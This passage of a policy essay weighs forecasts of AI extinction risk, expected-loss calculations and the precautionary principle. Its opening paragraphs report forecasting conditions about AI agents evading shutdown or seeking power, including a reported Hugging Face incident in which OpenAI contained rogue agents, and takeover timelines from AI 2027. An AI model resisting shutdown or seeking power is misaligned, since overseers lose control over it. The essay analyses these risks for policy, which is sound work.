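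Learning whether the finding about shutdown occurs would do most to bring the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The finding would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. It would not change the median concerned participant's estimate, partly because some in that group thought a successful test would prompt a better response. If 2030 passed without the finding, that estimate would fall to about 23 per cent.

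As of October 2026, none of the four conditions has clearly been met. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to meeting the first, but OpenAI took steps to contain the agents once it had identified them, so the attack does not show that they could evade shutdown. Whether the attack meets the fourth condition depends on what counts as seeking power, and on whether containing a group of agents counts as disabling the model behind them. There has apparently been no hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month. Claude's estimated 26 per cent share of Anthropic's research does not meet the third condition, because people supervised the work.

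The median member of each group would not change their estimate after some often-discussed events, such as American economic growth averaging 4 per cent, or AI writing published review articles and best-selling apps without human help. The sceptics already gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The two groups disagreed more about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

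Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Following trusted colleagues may be reasonable, since they could have noticed something new. But if members of a group mostly wait for one another to change their minds, their agreement adds little to the evidence they started with.

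### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Ordinary scoring does not work for a question about extinction by 2100, because nobody will be paid for correctly predicting extinction and the answer is decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

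The method works if careful thought brings forecasters closer to the truth, and if working out the truth is their best way to guess one another's answers. Researchers tested it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies and found the forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds. Careful forecasters have little evidence to bring them to the same answer, and they can now easily guess what others will say from the published medians from 2022. A forecaster who privately believes 5 per cent but expects the group to say 1 per cent earns more by answering 1 per cent. Estimates in a later tournament might therefore be closer together only because people had read the results of the first.

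Predictions about other people's answers can also mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* presented early results, which the institute later corrected because of an error involving a question that asked for such a prediction. Someone who is sure that AI progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, but that 20 per cent is a forecast of the panel's answers rather than of AI progress.

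### The 2026 panel and the authors of *AI 2027*

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to believe would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty.

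The panel returned to the question in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. AI counted as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2022 the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters, at least on the mathematical Olympiad.

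The panel's dates for AGI may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters had made the same mistake in 2022. The panel's late dates are therefore less reassuring, although doing well on benchmarks is easier than meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

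Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. One way to grade it is by how the project's forecasters have since changed their dates. They now forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter still.

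Its authors think the scenario was probably early, but perhaps by only about a year. Their median moved by more than a year in three months, so it was never very precise. Still, they had said they would revise their dates in both directions, and they have.

### What accuracy about capabilities supports

If an automated coder arrives in mid-2028, Kokotajlo and Lifland will deserve more trust about how fast AI advances than panels that expected slower progress. Their success would give much less support to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from development at full speed, because in Gan's model the dangerous period begins only at about the time such a coder arrives.

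The formula for Hubinger's warning shows how far a forecaster's good record should move a reader. A reader might give a 20 per cent chance that the dangerous systems will exist within ten years, and a 5 per cent chance that they would kill everyone if they did. Multiplying the two gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress puts the figures at 80 and 50 per cent, which gives 40 per cent. If the reader adopts the forecaster's 80 per cent but has no reason to adopt the 50, the reader's estimate rises to 4 per cent. The record justifies this fourfold increase, but the remaining tenfold difference depends on a judgement that the record has not tested.

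The same limit applies to the sceptics' mistakes. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so they deserve less trust when they argue that dangerous systems are far away. This matters for the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, whose median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. But underestimating progress does not show that they were wrong about how hard it would be to kill everyone. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster raised their estimate of extinction only to 1 per cent when asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070.

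Forecasts about how AI systems behave would be a better test of a warning than forecasts of benchmark scores. The collaboration included one such forecast, on whether METR would report the shutdown finding by the end of 2030. The concerned group gave this a 25 per cent chance and the sceptics 1 per cent. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views on this question should become 96 per cent confident in the concerned group's view if METR reports the finding, and 57 per cent confident in the sceptics' view if it does not. Such a report would be a striking success for the concerned group, but the two groups said they would still put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25 and 1 per cent respectively.

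## Setting the response by expected loss

A government can compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, both if the risk is 1 per cent and if it is 25 per cent. Some precautions are worth taking at either figure and others at neither, so the government can act before settling which figure is right.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Anyone who goes without it loses p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking if C is less than p × L, or

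p > C / L

If it removes only a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to C / (e × L).

The council values each life at $5 million, so 20,000 deaths in the town below the dam would be a loss of $100 billion. Emptying the reservoir costs $3 billion, which is worth it only if the chance of a burst exceeds 3 per cent, three times the engineer's estimate. The siren costs $10 million and would save half the residents, so it is worth buying if the chance exceeds 0.02 per cent. The council should therefore buy it even if it suspects that the engineer has exaggerated the danger fortyfold.

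### How many false alarms to accept

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risk of extinction, applied this rule to the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 in 100, which means accepting as many as 99 false alarms for each real attack. The boy in the fable was lying, but an honest lookout would also raise many false alarms, because a warning can be worth giving even when an attack is unlikely.

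One objection is that the people who answer an alarm may have less to lose than the person who raises it. Suppose the shepherd's ratio is 1 to 100 but his neighbours' is only 1 to 10, because few of the sheep are theirs. They should tolerate no more than nine false alarms for each attack. If the shepherd raises twenty per attack, he still gains by calling but they lose by answering, so they stay at home even when there is a wolf.

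The burdens of AI policy are uneven in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of restrictions on releasing models openly. A company that relies on free models would bear much of the burden but share the protection with everyone else, so it may reasonably stop heeding warnings sooner than a worried researcher would.

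Tornado warnings provide some evidence of how people react to false alarms, because about three-quarters of the warnings in the United States are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher in an area raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not what they believed the rate to be.

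In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) used surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast and reached a different conclusion. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) had already called the research on this question incomplete and inconclusive.

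Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. False alarms probably do some damage, though people have clearly not stopped listening to warnings when there are three false alarms for every real tornado. Nobody has tested whether they would still listen if there were 99. Sheltering from a tornado also takes minutes, whereas a pause in AI development could cost billions of dollars, so people would probably tolerate fewer false alarms about AI.

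Warnings might work better if they stated a probability. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that included one. If the shepherd could tell his neighbours that the chance of a wolf was 5 per cent, they would know to stay at home, and they would have more reason to come when he said it was 50 per cent.

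### Putting a price on a risk to everyone

Applying the rule to AI requires expressing the loss in dollars. US agencies do this for other hazards using the value of a statistical life, the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. They estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

If each life is valued at a round $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Eliminating a 1 per cent risk of everyone's death would be worth $34 trillion, and eliminating a one-in-a-million risk would be worth $3.4 billion. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a higher value of $14.2 million per life for 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline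 in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million. Using these figures raises the two results to $48.5 trillion and $4.85 billion.

The larger result probably overstates what people would give up to avoid large risks. A value of $14.2 million means that an average person would pay about $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Scaling this up to a 1 per cent chance gives $142,000, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Most people could not pay that, and those who did would have much less left for everything else.

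Officials also disagree about whether to use such figures at all. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine-particle and ozone pollution. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said its usual method suggested more certainty than the evidence allowed. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that such analyses have always involved uncertainty. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reports that the head of the agency told Congress in May that it was developing a more precise method. Air pollution has a far longer record of harm than AI, so a regulator that found the benefits of reducing it too uncertain to value in dollars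 would have even more reason to object to putting a dollar value on extinction.

The main uncertainty in the AI calculation, however, is the probability. Replacing the 1 per cent with the AI experts' median of 3 per cent from the 2022 tournament gives an expected loss of $146 trillion, while the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent gives $18 trillion. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should spend no more than $4.85 billion. Expected loss can therefore serve as a proportional baseline only for people who already roughly agree on the probability.

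People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree on particular measures. A programme that cost $400 billion would be worth its price if it cut the risk of everyone's death by 0.008 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent and an expert who puts it at 3 per cent could both support the programme if they believed it would achieve that reduction.

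### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19, which by his rough estimate killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans who caught or might have caught it. People responded by cutting back on activity, which cost the United States nearly 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort to reduce it might be justified.

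He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. Another difference is that people stayed at home while the disease was already killing others around them, so their behaviour shows how they respond to a visible danger, but not how much they would give up because of a forecast.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending on safety. At the end of a period of several years, humanity either dies out or survives. More spending lowers the chance of extinction but leaves less to consume. The person should go on spending until the last dollar reduces the risk by just enough to make up for the lost consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means that

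s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life worth $10 million equals about 180 years at the 2023 American average of $56,000 per person. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

For his main results, Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent over ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP on safety would remove a quarter of it. He places no value on future generations. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year under these assumptions and when one of them changes.

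| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2 per cent along with most of the other assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mainly where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

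The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of output and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years, so the cost is more than two and a half times the benefit. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts the cost of a ten-year period as if it lasted one year.

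If we count all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline falls to zero, because even the first dollars cost more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. The rough figure of 1.8 per cent shrinks about tenfold, and the simulated averages are probably too high for the same reason. Jones's paper still helps separate the size of the risk from the effect of spending, but its headline percentages are weak support for a budget.

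### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that the United States spends far too little, but they start with a list of measures instead of a model of the whole economy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a hundred million times the 50-death threshold in some AI laws. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk this century: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if it stays constant. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

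Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, of which AI might account for up to $10 billion. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Since a catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, so the package is worth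 more than it costs even if future generations count for nothing.

Many people who want more spending on these risks argue instead from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that if the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, governments should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend much more than they do today, but without making such sacrifices.

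The weakest part of their calculation is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They support it by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the coming decade and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. At $400 billion, the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so the estimate has little room for error under their most cautious assumptions. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would leave ample room, but they don't derive that figure either.

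Their package would cost about 1.4 per cent of one year's GDP and remove risk about 20 times as cheaply as the first dollars spent in Jones's model. This is possible, since governments would presumably fund the best projects first. But this difference means that the case for spending depends at least as much on what money can achieve as on the size of the risk, and the public argument has been almost entirely about the size of the risk.

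The pandemic measures in the package can be assessed against past harm, without forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The AI measures have no comparable record to support them, but at $10 billion they would be worth their cost if they reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, on the same cautious assumptions.

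### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a limit on risk instead of weighing each precaution separately. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the ordinary risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year.

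British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Cost-benefit analysis applies only between these limits, where operators must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

Aircraft designers have to show that each type of failure that would destroy a plane is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident from system faults in 10 million hours. They assumed that each plane had about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, so they limited each failure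 to one in a billion hours.

Realised harm helped to set both limits. The aviation limit came from earlier aircraft accidents, and nobody can copy that method for AI. The nuclear goal came from deaths in ordinary accidents, so regulators did not need a history of reactor disasters to set it. Regulators could choose a limit for AI in the same way.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much looser limit. Gan reports that its example is a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce. A company at the cap for a year would create an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. If everyone died in that catastrophe, each person's yearly risk would be more than 200,000 times the American goal for people living near a reactor. Three companies at the cap for 18 months would create a risk of about 42 per cent.

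The proposers set the cap so high because they expect development at full speed to be far more dangerous, and because they worry that a country that slowed down would lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader cannot delay for much longer than that. The proposers based the figure on what they think is achievable rather than on what people would tolerate from any other industry.

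Gan calculated whether a company could keep to a similar cap without falling more than a year behind schedule. In his scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Even if the company used all its computing power for that research, it would need at least 17 months to reduce the danger enough. It could meet both limits only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, and nobody has measured this productivity.

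Assessors would also have to measure the risk itself. Aircraft engineers can test a part thousands of times, and nuclear engineers can at least model a plant, though their models have probably been too optimistic. For AI, one assessor might put the monthly risk at 2 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, and the first would stop a company that the second would let continue. People would therefore still dispute the probability under a numerical limit, but they would have to say in advance what result would be too high.

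### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics of expected-loss arguments say that warnings about extinction share a flaw with Pascal's argument. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies a response, which they say favors whoever describes the worst disaster.

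The American sum avoids this problem because no disaster can kill more than 341.8 million Americans, so eliminating a one-in-a-trillion risk is worth only about $4,850. The problem returns when people count everyone who might live in the future. If a catastrophe would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk is worth $142 billion. Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid this conclusion.

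Hubinger's 10 per cent is also far larger than the tiny chance in Pascal's argument, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. This comparison does not show that the 10 per cent is right, however, because a large estimate can also lack evidence.

A better version of Pascal's problem is that a response might increase the risk it is meant to reduce. A ban on training in one country might lower the risk, or it might raise it by giving the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose a measure has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by only 0.002 points, a fiftieth of the intended effect. Its value to Americans is then $97 billion, rather than the $4.85 trillion it would be worth if it were certain to work. Multiplying a huge loss by the intended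 effect alone greatly overstates what such a measure is worth.

A more technical difficulty is that the expected loss can be infinite if very bad outcomes are not rare enough. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the dismal theorem. It is related to the infinite average loss that some power laws imply.

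In Jones's model, each halving of consumption is twice as painful as the last. Under the same assumption, suppose a disaster halves consumption with probability one half, cuts it to a quarter with probability one quarter, to an eighth with probability one eighth, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but about twice as bad, so each adds about the same amount to the expected loss. If consumption can fall without limit, the total is infinite, even if the disaster has only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

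A limit on the worst outcome removes the infinity. If consumption cannot fall below about a thousandth of its present level, the expected loss in a disaster is ten times the loss from halving consumption once. If the limit is a millionth, the expected loss is twenty times the loss from one halving. Weitzman recognised that the answer would then depend on where the analyst set the limit, which data cannot determine.

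The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Extreme outcomes must be likely enough, and the pain of losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite and ordinary analysis can still be used.

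Jones and the US agencies assign each death a fixed cost, which already meets Nordhaus's objection in the case of extinction. The dismal theorem is therefore a poor reason to reject their calculations. It is a better reason to distrust estimates for catastrophes that leave survivors in extreme poverty, because those estimates may depend mostly on an assumption about the worst case.

### Several catastrophes and one budget

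A calculation that is sound for one catastrophe can mislead when there are several, as Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). A society might be wrong to prevent every disaster even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. Each project leaves people with less to spend, so paying for the next one is a greater sacrifice.

Suppose a society faces five similar catastrophes. It would give up 20 per cent of its consumption permanently to be rid of any one of them, and preventing each costs 15 per cent. Each project therefore passes a cost-benefit test alone. In Martin and Pindyck's model, with the attitude to risk that Jones uses, the benefits add up while the costs multiply. The result of preventing n catastrophes is

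(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85ⁿ

where 1 is the result of doing nothing and higher is better.

| Catastrophes prevented | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.998 |

The society should prevent two and live with the other three. Preventing all five would leave it slightly worse off than preventing none.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk, since people concerned about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change could ask for similar amounts. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about 0.14 per cent of GDP a year and already covers three of these dangers. At that scale, a government can consider measures one at a time without much error, though it should still start with those that save the most lives per dollar.

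### What delay would cost

Slowing AI would delay its benefits, and that delay counts as a loss. In Gan's scenario, one way of keeping to the risk limit would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent if safety research were only just productive enough. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, and everything they would otherwise have received in the first two years. Gan does not convert lost services and lives into a common unit, so his figures do not show whether the exchange is worthwhile.

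In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers a choice between developing AI with a one-time risk of killing everyone and never developing it. If AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, people for whom extra consumption loses its value slowly should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. For people who are more averse to risk, the limit is 2 per cent or less, because extra consumption is worth little to them once they are rich. For these people, the limit rises to about 25 per cent if AI also halves death rates, because they then gain years of life as well as more possessions.

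These figures do not justify refusing a short delay, because Jones compares having AI with never having it, whereas a delay postpones the benefits. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 1.5 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or 0.44 per cent of the population. The delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.44 percentage points.

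That threshold counts every death equally. It would be lower if it counted years of life lost, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. It would fall further if AI took years to improve medicine. But a pause that companies spent without learning how to make AI safer would do harm and bring little benefit. Supporters of a delay need to explain what people would do with the time.

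### Estimating losses nobody has seen

All these calculations start with a known kind of loss, usually the death of everyone. Losses from smaller AI catastrophes are harder to estimate because analysts may not know what those catastrophes would look like. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The groups would repeat the exercise regularly, so that the estimates gradually covered events nobody had previously imagined.

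Suppose the underwriters assess three scenarios, none of which has ever happened.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a payment network | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Shutdown of a regional power grid | 0.1% | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Failure of several national systems together | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The expected loss is $170 million a year, while an estimate based only on past losses would be zero. The least likely scenario contributes the largest share of the expected loss, as it does with asteroids.

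*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent. A writer who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to think it more likely than it is. Detail also lets an underwriter check each step of a scenario. If a scenario requires five steps and each has an even chance of failing, the scenario has about a 3 per cent chance of happening. The method can therefore reduce alarm as well as increase it.

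The proposal is modeled on an exercise that the US government runs with insurers under its terrorism insurance law. One scenario is a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The government specifies the time, the wind and the area of contamination, and asks each insurer to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

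Insurers can answer these questions because they know which buildings they cover and how much it costs to clean or replace them, but the questions are about what the explosion would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. Underwriters could estimate the cost of a week without electricity in much the same way. They would still have to estimate the chance that an AI system causes one, which would require evidence about what such systems can do and how well the grid's defences work.

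## Setting the response by evidence other than harm

Governments often restrict a product before it has hurt anyone and before anyone can say how likely it is to do so. They act on other evidence, such as a laboratory test or a known way the product could cause harm. European law sets conditions for doing this, and several AI companies have written similar rules of their own. Either might provide a baseline for AI that doesn't require a past catastrophe or an agreed probability of one.

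### What European law requires of a precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intends to apply the principle, mainly to threats to health and the environment. Officials must first identify a harmful effect that a product or process might have. Scientists then evaluate the evidence as completely as they can. The principle applies if they find reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials should not then treat the lack of a proven cause or a numerical probability as a reason to do nothing. They should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if that minority is credible and reputable.

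Officials could therefore act under these guidelines even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, nobody can justify a probability of extinction. Vermeer's complaint that extinction forecasts depend on untestable assumptions is more serious, because officials need a scientific evaluation before they can invoke the principle, and scientists cannot evaluate claims that nobody can test.

Under the guidelines, any measure must then be proportionate to the level of protection that society has chosen, rather than to the harm that has already occurred. Officials should prefer a less restrictive measure if it protects people equally well, and should not aim for zero risk. A complete ban is excessive in some cases and the only response that works in others. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They should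 count harms that would appear only after ten or twenty years, because people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure.

This partly supplies the criterion that Waddington found missing. Once a government has chosen a level of protection, people can argue about whether a measure goes further than it needs to. But the European Commission treats choosing an acceptable level as a political decision that science cannot make. A government that set a tolerable-risk limit would still have to estimate the risk from AI.

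For medicines, pesticides and food additives, the law avoids this problem by requiring companies to show that a product is safe before they sell it. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to demonstrate the danger, although officials can shift the burden to the producer case by case. A new medicine has no record of harming the public, and nobody takes this as proof that it is safe. If the same rule applied to AI models, a company could not defend a new model by pointing out that it had not yet hurt anybody.

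### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance. If governments must avoid every step that creates a risk of serious harm, they often have no permissible option, because regulation and inaction both create such risks.

The strong principle would forbid a national ban on training stronger AI models, because a ban might give the lead to a less careful country. It would also forbid leaving that training legal. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they consider only some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone gains, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who has just read about the attack on Hugging Face may therefore see a ban as the cautious choice, while someone who has just read about a rival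 country's progress may think it more cautious to keep training.

A weaker version of the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It avoids the contradiction, but critics call it trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to find a version that is neither contradictory nor trivial. He builds each version from three parts: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution should follow. His consistency test requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. His efficiency test then selects the least costly of the precautions that pass.

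Suppose a government acts whenever credible scientific evidence suggests that something could cause a catastrophe. It is considering a national ban on training AI models and two schemes for testing models before release. If equally credible evidence suggests that the ban could cause a catastrophe by giving a reckless rival the lead, the ban fails the consistency test. The testing schemes would cost money and delay products, but they pass if no credible evidence suggests that they could cause a catastrophe. If both schemes offer the same protection, the government should choose the cheaper one.

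The consistency test is useful because it applies one standard of evidence to both sides. Critics who dismiss extinction by AI as speculation cannot oppose a ban because of an equally speculative danger from a rival, and supporters of the ban cannot demand proof of that danger while accepting a loose argument for extinction. Steel's tests do not end the dispute, because people will still disagree about which scenarios are credible. But they do answer Sunstein's charge that precaution must forbid everything, since some measures carry no comparable danger of their own.

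### Choosing without probabilities

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) accepts that regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities to possible outcomes, and suggests that AI may be such a case. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921.

Regulators may be able to decide on a rule without knowing how large its benefits will be. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall. This does not work for AI if the possible results run from great prosperity to extinction, because the range then includes both strong reasons to act and strong reasons not to.

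When the probabilities are unknown, some people would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should take the second. Lawfare recommends a similar approach to AI, arguing that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even if its costs and benefits are uncertain.

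Gardiner limits the rule to cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains they would give up, and faces a realistic disaster they could hardly accept. A permanent halt to AI development fails the second condition, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth they might lose. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping to make weapons comes much closer to meeting it, since most users would lose very little.

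Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly every rule recommends a precaution that has almost no drawbacks and prevents a disaster, so the example does not show what to do when the precaution has serious ones. He is right about a ban or a long pause. But the easy cases still matter because some critics want governments to wait for proof of harm before taking any step against catastrophic risks.

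### How much testing a model warrants

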